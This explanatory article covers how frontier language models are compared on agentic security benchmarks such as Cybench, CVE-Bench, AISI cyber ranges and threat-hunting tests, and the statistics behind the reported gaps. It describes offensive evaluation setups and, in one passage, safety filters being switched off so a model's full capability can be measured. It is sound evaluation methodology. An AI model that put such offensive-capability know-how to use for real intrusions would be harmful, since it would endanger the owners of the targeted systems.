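# Differences between frontier language models on agentic security tasks, and what they mean for testing autonomous agents

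## What an agentic security task is and how models are compared on one

An agentic security task is computer-security work that a language model carries out by itself over many steps, running commands and reading their output. The work may be an attack, such as breaking into a simulated company network, or a defence, such as working out from a server's logs how an intruder got in. A language model working this way is called an agent, and the program, server or network it works on is called the target. Companies, governments and universities give the same tasks to many models, and the difference in performance between two models is called a capability gap. These gaps are often large, but their size depends a good deal on how the tester measures them.

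### The agent loop

Suppose a tester puts a practice server on a closed network, gives an agent the server's address and a command line, and asks which software the server runs. The agent first scans the server's network ports to see which ones respond. Only one does, and it is a port that web servers use. The agent requests the front page at that port and finds a product name but no version number. It then requests the help page, finds the version and submits its answer. These steps are easy, but the agent could not choose its second command until it had read the reply to the first, and misreading that reply would have made everything afterwards go wrong.

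Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, wrote the loop down in three lines. At step *t* the agent has a memory *m*, and the target and its surroundings are in some state *s*:

- Act: from the memory *m*ₜ the agent produces a response *r*ₜ, which contains an action *a*ₜ.
- Execute: the surrounding software runs *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ₋₁, which gives a new state *s*ₜ and an observation *o*ₜ.
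- Update: *m*ₜ, *r*ₜ and *o*ₜ together make the next memory, *m*ₜ₊₁.

The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. One complete attempt of this kind is a run.

The model supplies only the response. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model would forget different things in different scaffolds. In the original Cybench agent, the memory held the first prompt and the last three exchanges, so a fact found at step 5 was gone by step 9 unless the model had repeated it in its own notes. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a scaffold that keeps the whole history and condenses it once it fills 90% of the text the model can take in at once.

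An agent's score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report that a good match between the two makes a difference of up to a factor of 2.6 in contests where each agent attacks its opponents' services while defending its own.

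### Four kinds of task

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups 19 offensive test suites by whether they use puzzles, known flaws in real software, or whole networks. Defensive investigation is a fourth kind of task. For each kind, it helps to ask what the agent is given and what counts as success.

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained puzzle whose solution is a secret string, the flag. In Cybench, a set of such challenges compiled by Zhang and colleagues, the agent receives a short statement of the goal and some starter files. In one challenge it gets the source code of a login page with a dummy flag inside, while the real flag is on a server that runs the same code. A program compares the submitted string with the answer and awards 1 or 0. This scoring is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but as He and colleagues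 point out, a run that fails only at the last step scores the same as one that made no progress. Cybench therefore also splits each challenge into subtasks with their own questions, so that an agent can earn partial credit, such as four fifths of a point. It measures difficulty by how long the fastest team took in human competitions, which ranged from 2 minutes for the easiest challenge to 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

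Exploitation tasks use flaws in real software, which testers usually identify by CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that dates from 1999, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. The MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship. Each entry is numbered by year and serial number, and describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. For example, CVE-2024-4223 is a missing permission check in a WordPress plug-in for online courses. The flaw let people without an account change or delete data.

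In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 40 web applications with critical-severity flaws, each of which took 5 to 24 hours of human work. The agent receives the application's address and a list of eight damaging outcomes, such as making the site unresponsive or logging in as its administrator. It succeeds if it achieves any one of them, which a grading program checks. In the "one-day" setting the agent also receives the published description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it must find the flaw without that description. In the security trade, a zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not know about yet, but every flaw in CVE-Bench is public, so a model may have read its description in training.

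A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the agent must chain many steps together. The agent normally starts with a foothold, meaning access to a machine inside the network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having 32 steps, four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Success can mean finishing all 32 steps or getting further than another model. Nobody defends the network, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that many tests of this sort use small networks with a fixed route through them.

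In a defensive investigation, the agent receives evidence and has to reconstruct what happened. The evidence may be a searchable store of logs. Kassianik and colleagues used a public exercise from the log-software company Splunk, with 31 questions worth 10,300 points. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) generates its questions from a graph of linked log entries, using one entry as the background to a question and another as its answer. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a copy of the whole disk of a hacked machine, along with the alerts from its security software. The agent has to write reports on the intrusion and a plan for repair. Three language models then grade these against checkpoints written by security experts, with a total of 280 checkpoints across ten machines.

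Investigation tasks have no clear end point, unlike attacks, where finding one way in is enough. An investigator should find everything the intruder left without flagging anything innocent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tests for false alarms by including 15 scenarios with no attack among its 51. A model that always reports an attack would catch every real one but raise a false alarm in the other 15. Which model ranks higher can therefore depend on how a tester weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

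### Four ways to state a gap

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of tasks or runs that end in success. It means little without the token budget and the number of tries a model gets. The token budget is the most text a model may read and write in a run (a token is a word or part of one), and it serves as a rough measure of computing effort. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps it at 2.5 million tokens for a short task and 100 million for a range. The institute keeps the lower cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. To account for multiple tries, testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. This can only rise as *k* grows, so one team's pass@5 is not directly comparable with another's pass@1.

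On ranges, testers also count the steps a model completes, usually averaged over several runs. This shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. But it treats all steps as equal, and one hard early step can hold back a model that would have completed most of the later ones.

Cost per solve is the amount spent running a model for each task it solves, and there are at least two ways to calculate it. Kassianik and colleagues divided the total cost of a model's runs, including failed ones, by the number of challenges it solved. AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved every time, which leaves out the cost of failures. Either figure can mislead on its own. In Kassianik and colleagues' table of CTF results, for example, the model with the lowest cost per solve refused nine runs in ten and so cost almost nothing to run.

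Finally, a tester can state the gap between models in months. AISI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, in this way. It finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counts the time between their releases. The figure is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the difference in skill. A six-month lag represents a larger difference in skill when the leading models are improving quickly.

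An invented pair of models shows how much these measures can conflict. Alder and Birch each try 100 CTFs once and a 32-step range ten times. Alder stops at step 18 in every range run. Birch finishes the range three times and stops at step 8 in the other seven runs.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs solved, of 100 | 80 | 72 | Alder, by 8 points |
| Total spent on CTFs | $400 | $72 | |
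| Cost per solve | $5.00 | $1.00 | Birch, by a factor of five |
| Average range steps, of 32 | 18 | 15.2 | Alder |
| Complete range runs, of 10 | 0 | 3 | Birch |

Suppose that Birch came out in July and that an older model from Alder's maker, released in January, also solved 72 of the CTFs. Birch is then six months behind Alder's maker. If the older model had come out in April, the lag would be three months, even though the models' abilities would be the same. Birch has no lag on complete range runs, because it leads there. Alder might well lose its lead in success rate too if spending were capped at one dollar per challenge, because its average attempt costs four dollars.

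All of these figures are arithmetically correct, but they may not measure skill. One reason is contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked for it by asking models the Splunk questions without access to the logs, and some models still produced a substantial share of the answers. Because that share differed from model to model, contamination can distort the gap between models as well as their scores.

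A score or ranking transfers if it also holds on targets outside the set used to produce it. He and colleagues doubt that CTF results transfer to real engagements, where an attacker must first find a weak machine and get past live defences. Anand and colleagues found that even with the targets unchanged, the same prompt change helped some models and hurt others. They warn against using their test to rank models unless the tester has tried a range of such changes.

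### Who runs the tests, and what they want from them

Developers test their own models, often with outside help. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by the testing firm Irregular, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the laboratories that use the firm's tasks. Governments have their own testers, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. These testers sometimes get access to a model before its public release, but only briefly. In a talk on *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the institute said this short access was part of the reason it committed early to automated tests. University groups wrote Cybench and CVE-Bench, and companies often work with universities, as Alibaba did on SecRespond and Google did on the log tests of Anand and colleagues.

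These groups want to know the gap between models for different reasons, and the reason affects how the models should be tested. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, or under which restrictions, needs to know the most it could do in the wrong hands. This requires strong elicitation. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show its ability through prompts, tools and budget. For the same reason, CAISI (2026) switched off the safety filters on the American closed models in a joint test with AISI.

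Public-sector defenders care more about time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period of preparation, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A company choosing a model for its security team wants to know what it gets for its money from the product on sale. Kassianik and colleagues, writing for such companies, left the safeguards on, capped spending and counted a refused challenge as a failure. A very capable model with strict filters could come first in CAISI's kind of test and last in theirs without either team having made a mistake.

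Some of the testers also have something to sell. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ranges alongside the firm's offensive security services and quotes AISI thanking the firm for ranges it built. Alias Robotics, the firm behind CAIBench, develops its own agent framework, CAI. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells continuous attack testing by AI, calls the public tests "useless" and says his company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Such firms have practical knowledge that universities often lack. Their commercial interest is a reason to prefer results from firms that publish their tasks and transcripts, so that people with nothing to sell can rerun the tests, but it does not make the firms' numbers wrong.

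## How the arithmetic of long tasks enlarges or hides a gap

When a task has many steps, a small difference in how reliably two models carry out each step can become a large difference in how often they finish the task. Giving both models many tries can shrink even a large gap to almost nothing. A measured gap may also be based on too few runs or too few targets to show which model is better.

### Chains of steps

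Suppose an agent must complete *n* steps in a row, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of completing the whole task is *p*ⁿ. At 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, an agent that is 95% reliable per step finishes about 19% of its runs and one that is 99% reliable finishes about 72%, so a 4-point gap per step becomes a gap of about 53 points over the whole task.

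The gap does not keep growing with length, however:

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 8 | 66% | 92% | 26 |
| 32 | 19% | 72% | 53 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 36 |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 5% | 5 |

If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The gap in success rate between agents with 95% and 99% reliability per step peaks at about 40 steps. On much longer tasks both agents nearly always fail, and their success rates look alike again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges this formula to give the task length at which an agent reaches a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a success rate of 50%, this is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so small differences in reliability per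 step become large differences in task length.

If the agents can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75% for one agent and from 99% to 99.99% for the other. Over 32 steps they finish about 92% and 99.7% of their runs, so the retry cuts the gap from 53 points to about 7. This assumes that each agent notices every failure and that its second try is as likely to succeed as its first. If the second try works only half the time, perhaps because the agent repeats its mistake, they finish about 44% and 85% of their runs.

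Steps in a real network also differ in difficulty. An agent that completes 31 steps with 99.9% reliability and one step with 30% finishes 29% of its runs. Its average reliability per step is nearly 98%, and if every step were that reliable, it would finish about 48%. A hint that got it past the hard step would raise its completion rate to 97%. Another model may struggle at a different step, so the gap between the two can depend on which skills the designer of the range happened to require.

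Independence fails for other reasons too. An agent that cannot break into one machine may back up and try another route, so the failure slows the run but does not end it. Mistakes can also carry forward, as when an agent misreads an early scan and then fails several later steps because of it. Failures then cluster in certain runs, so for a given number of failed steps, more runs have no failures than *p*ⁿ predicts.

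Several researchers have compared the chain model with data on how success falls as tasks get longer, measured by the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord used results from 170 tasks assembled by the research organisation METR. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted them about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. If the chance is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, which showed that for every AI model the chance of failure per minute fell as the task went on.

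But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose an agent has 99% reliability per step on half of its targets and 80% on the rest. It completes 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks. Its reliability on each target never changes, yet its chance of success appears to rise from 51% over the first ten steps to 82% over the next ten, because most of the runs that survive the first ten steps are on the easier targets.

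Experiments that measure performance within tasks suggest that a step often becomes harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave two open models the same task at two lengths, and in all four experiments doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on 23,392 runs by ten models. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where the chain model predicts 33%. Yet three of the ten models solved at least 79% of the longest tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that limiting the text an agent can see makes its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law, which seems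 about right. Independent compounding explains why gaps can be large on ranges, but it is not a reliable way to predict a range score from scores on short puzzles.

### Repeated attempts

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Two models that succeed in 5% and 20% of single runs are 15 points apart at *k* = 1. At *k* = 10, meaning ten independent tries, their chances of at least one success are 40% and 89%, a gap of 49 points. For two models at 20% and 50%, the chances after ten tries are 89% and 99.9%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 11. Every such gap eventually shrinks as the number of tries grows. The gap between the models at 5% and 20% is widest at nine tries and falls below 8 points by the fiftieth.

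The right number of tries depends on what the result is for. An attacker whom nobody is watching may be able to try ten times and needs only one success. A company that relies on an agent to investigate alerts needs it to succeed every time. The company should therefore look at pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which is *p*ᵏ for a single task with a success rate of *p* per run. Models that succeed on 90% and 99% of single runs differ much more over ten runs, where their chances of succeeding every time are 35% and 90%.

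Both formulas apply to one task at a time. A model that always solves 20 of 100 challenges and never solves the other 80 scores 20% on both pass@1 and pass@10, but putting its 20% average into the formula would give 89% for pass@10. Real agents fall somewhere between no gain from retries and the gain the formula predicts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software bugs. One agent solved 34.4% of them on a single try and 52.9% with five tries, while the formula predicts 88% from its average. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, the model Astra solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so five tries raised its score only from 87.2% to 88%.

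For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compute pass@k for each task and then take the average. If a model succeeds in *c* of *N* runs at a task, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain a success:

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 3 successes in 10 runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. With 6 successes in 10, every group of five contains one, and the estimate is 100%.

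Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. On single tries, the trained version led by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. With five tries per task, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost vanished. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A tester who looked only at pass@20 would have missed this improvement.

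### Few runs

Range runs are expensive, so testers often do ten or fewer per model. In tests by AISI, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates for counts like these. For an observed share *p̂* in *n* runs it is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

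with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It assumes independent runs with the same chance of success. Six successes in ten give an interval of about 31% to 83%, and three in ten give about 11% to 60%.

These intervals overlap substantially. If the models were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the counts are weak evidence that one model is better at this range. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, a tester would need about 42 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

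If one model succeeds in all twelve runs and another in none of twelve, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 76% to 100% and 0% to 24%. Equally good models would produce such a split less than once in a million times. Long tasks make these splits fairly likely because differences in reliability per step compound. Over 32 steps, a model that is 99.9% reliable per step completes the task 97% of the time, while one that is 90% reliable completes it 3% of the time.

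The textbook alternative to Wilson's formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), relies on a normal approximation. For twelve successes in twelve attempts, it gives 100% with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such approximations below a few hundred data points, because the error bars are usually far too small. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times against one server, and the Wilson interval still extended about 10 percentage points either way near a 50% success rate. Erdem notes that earlier studies of AI attackers typically did between one and ten runs per model.

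Scores on large sets of tasks are noisy too. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents through the same 500 bugs ten times, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the models' sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They recommend choosing the number of runs in advance, based on the size of the difference that matters. At typical noise levels, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of 2 points, while a difference of 1 point takes 36.

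### Few targets

Twelve successes in twelve on one range are strong evidence about that range and weak evidence about any other. To see how much the number of targets matters, suppose a tester draws *m* targets at random from the kind of interest and runs a model *k* times on each. The variance of its average score is

*s*_b²/*m* + *s*_w²/(*mk*).

Here *s*_b² is the variance of the model's true success rate across targets, and *s*_w² is the average variance between runs on the same target. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Adding runs per target reduces only the second term.

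For a model that succeeds half the time overall, the two variances add up to 0.25. If they are equal, at 0.125 each, a budget of 300 runs gives these results:

| Targets | Runs on each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 35 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 |

Even an unlimited number of runs on 30 targets would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. A tester who treats repeated runs as new targets will underestimate this error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Counting the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

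In practice, the variance between targets can be larger than the variance between runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent tried 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, and differences between runs on the same task made up only 34% of the total variance. With four runs per task, its average success rate of about 20% had a standard error of 1 point for those 128 tasks. By the formula above, the standard error is about 3 points when that average is used to estimate success on other tasks of the same kind. METR's data show a similar pattern: according to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

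Both standard errors are correct, but for different questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so NIST urges testers to state which one they mean. To account for both sources of variation when estimating the length of security task that a model can complete, AISI repeatedly resamples its tasks and the runs within them. It also notes that only six of its tasks are eight hours or longer, which leaves its estimates for the longest tasks uncertain.

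Related targets provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same text. In security testing, the 32 steps of a range are parts of one target, not 32, and several puzzles built on the same web application may not be independent either.

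If building a new target costs as much as *C* runs, the best number of runs per target under survey sampling theory is √(*C s*_w²/*s*_b²), where *s*_w² is the variance between runs on the same target and *s*_b² is the variance between targets. With equal variances and a target that costs as much as 25 runs, this comes to five. A tester who does not know the variances can start with a few runs per target and check how often the results differ. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to set error margins from these differences. On a coding test, its intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling at the same cost. The number of tasks needed also varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) finds that testers could settle most comparisons with 15% of the tasks in one benchmark but needed 90% in another.

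### Comparing models on the same targets

Suppose two models each try 100 targets once, and one solves 60 while the other solves 50. If the stronger model solves all 50 of the weaker model's targets, they disagree on only ten, all solved by the stronger model. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided about 0.2% of the time. If instead the stronger model alone solves 35 targets and the weaker model alone solves 25, equally good models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which one occurred unless the tester publishes results for each target.

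This is a paired comparison. In general, the variance of the difference between two average scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the covariance is positive when the two models tend to find the same targets hard. Take 100 targets with three runs each, and the variances of 0.125 used above. If the models face different targets, the standard error of the gap is 5.8 points. If they face the same targets and their true success rates across them have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 3.7 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, since the tester has to run both models anyway.

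Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. In this example it removes 80% of the variance from targets and none of the variance from runs, so run noise becomes the larger part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same on most of the tests he examined. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately had to differ by about 11 points for statistical significance. With pairing and repeated answers, 2 to 4 points were typically enough. He doubts that hard tasks make up for having few of them, though some designers of agent tests with fewer than 100 tasks appear to assume they do.

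Comparing more models creates more chances of finding a difference that isn't real. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about two false differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

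None of this accounts for the effect of the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of the variation in scores on nine agent benchmarks reflected differences that would persist under new conditions. The share was at least 93% for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 15% to 84% for rankings of the models themselves, because changing the scaffold could change which model scored higher. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most 10 percentage points. They recommend that testers who want to compare models run them in several scaffolds before adding more tasks.

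## Scores on self-contained challenges, offensive and defensive

### AISI's narrow tasks

Besides its ranges, AISI has a suite of 95 tasks, which it calls narrow because each tests a specific skill in isolation. The skills include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. The four difficulty levels are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports recent models' scores as averages over five runs, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones.

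No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. About a year later, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% at that level, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. These percentages fit 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 runs (21 tasks with five runs each), which would put GPT-5.5 only three runs ahead of Mythos Preview. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired comparisons (equal variances and a correlation of 0.8), the standard error of a gap would be about 7 points. The results are therefore good evidence that the top two models are better than the other two, but they don't show which of the top two is better.

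AISI had given Mythos Preview a higher score, 73%, in April. The difference from 68.6% is about five runs in 105, which is more than GPT-5.5's lead. The difference could come from chance, a small change to the tasks or a different version of the model.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the models of autumn 2026 on a cyber range, not on narrow tasks. But a Cisco test, described below, includes separate challenges for that generation of models.

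### Time horizons

A score of 70% on one suite may represent more skill than 90% on another. Time horizons are meant to provide a common scale. AISI assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 80%. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

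METR, which uses the same approach for software tasks, fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The task length for any other success rate *s* is then

*t*ₛ = *h* × ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(1/*b*).

If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 30 minutes. If *b* is 2, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of one hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons, and the 80% horizon is closer to what a user who depends on the agent would care about.

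In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and nearly 6 at the second. Leaving out any one model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends.

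A tester can use the doubling time to convert a difference in horizon into a lag. A model whose horizon is a quarter as long as another's is two doublings behind, or 16 months at the slower rate and about 9 months at the faster one. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, which at the faster rate would correspond to horizons 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter.

The method stops working when a model rarely fails, because it needs failures to locate where the curve bends. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more in every run. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Suppose a model attempts each of six ten-hour tasks five times. With *b* = 1, it would succeed in every run 6% of the time if its 50% horizon were 100 hours, 74% of the time if it were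 1,000 hours, and 97% of the time if it were 10,000 hours. The results can rule out short horizons, but they can hardly distinguish a horizon of 1,000 hours (about half a year of full-time work) from one of 10,000 hours (about five years).

AISI gets around this partly by keeping the limit of 2.5 million tokens, which causes enough failures to fit a curve. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But on AISI's ranges, recent models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so horizons measured under a low limit probably understate the newest models' lead.

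### Saturation on Cybench

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Most models scored below 25% on the Cybench puzzles through late 2024. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, although some results cover only a subset of the puzzles. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues reported 94.1% for GPT-5.5, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run.

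The logistic curve shows what this does to a gap. Take two models with 50% horizons of 10 and 100 hours, and again let *b* be 1:

| Time a human expert needs | 10-hour model | 100-hour model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 99.5% | 4 |
| 3 hours | 77% | 97% | 20 |
| 30 hours | 25% | 77% | 52 |
| 300 hours | 3% | 25% | 22 |

One model can handle tasks ten times as long as the other can, but their scores on the easiest set differ by only 4 points. On the 39 Cybench challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used, 4 points would be fewer than two challenges. The gap also shrinks on very hard tasks and on very long chains of steps.

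When models score near the ceiling, the remaining gap between them may have little to do with skill. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved the challenge in 110 of its 117 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classified the other seven as refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, solved the challenge in 77 runs (65.8%), refused in 39, and failed without refusing in one. Refusals therefore account for 32 of the 33 runs that separate the two models. Terra might have failed some of the challenges it refused, but the 28-point gap is weak evidence of how good either model is at hacking.

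High scores can also include shortcut solves. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checks for them in runs on Cybench and three other suites.

A tester can restore some of the spread in scores by lowering the spending limit. At $0.80 per run, GPT-5.5 leads the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash by 15 points on Cybench, compared with 8 points at $2.10. But this measures how cheaply the models solve puzzles, so a tester who wants to know which puzzles they can solve at all needs harder tasks. Irregular keeps its own tasks private, which reduces contamination. On the hardest ones, the average score of leading models was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn, so harder tasks may not stay useful for long. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were "intended to be challenging for years"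 but "are saturated in months".

### Simbian's test of threat hunting

Defensive tests can have the opposite problem. Threat hunting is the search for an intruder in a system's records without a specific alert to follow up. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests this with recordings of 106 attack procedures, 105 of which appear in the 26 simulated campaigns it used. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and must submit the exact time of each malicious event, with no questions to guide it. Each agent also receives a threat briefing and may make 50 database queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

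The test groups attacks by tactic, which is the intruder's aim at that point, such as collecting data. To pass, an agent must find at least half of the malicious events under every tactic. Simbian, the company behind the test, listed 11 models in its announcement, and none passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In a paper covering five of the models, Chona and colleagues found that it reached the pass mark on 5 of 13 tactics, while the other four reached it on none.

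Black Hat MEA gives these results for three of the 11:

| Model | Coverage score | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 1.44% | $0.19 |

Opus leads GPT-5 by 29 points on coverage but by about 2 on events found, so anyone who quotes the result should say which measure they mean. Simbian describes the coverage score as the average share of attack evidence that a model detected per tactic. Jacobs reports in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that Opus's score ranged from 25% on its weakest tactic to 63% on its strongest. It is hard to see how a model could find at least 25% of the events under each tactic but only 4.49% of all events, so coverage probably counts something looser than correctly submitted events.

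The agents may have detected more than 5% of the attacks despite finding a low share of the events, because an intrusion can leave hundreds of nearly identical records, and an analyst who reports a few of them may have found the intruder. However, some agents stopped too soon. Jacobs reports that mid-priced models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs because they assessed the task as complete.

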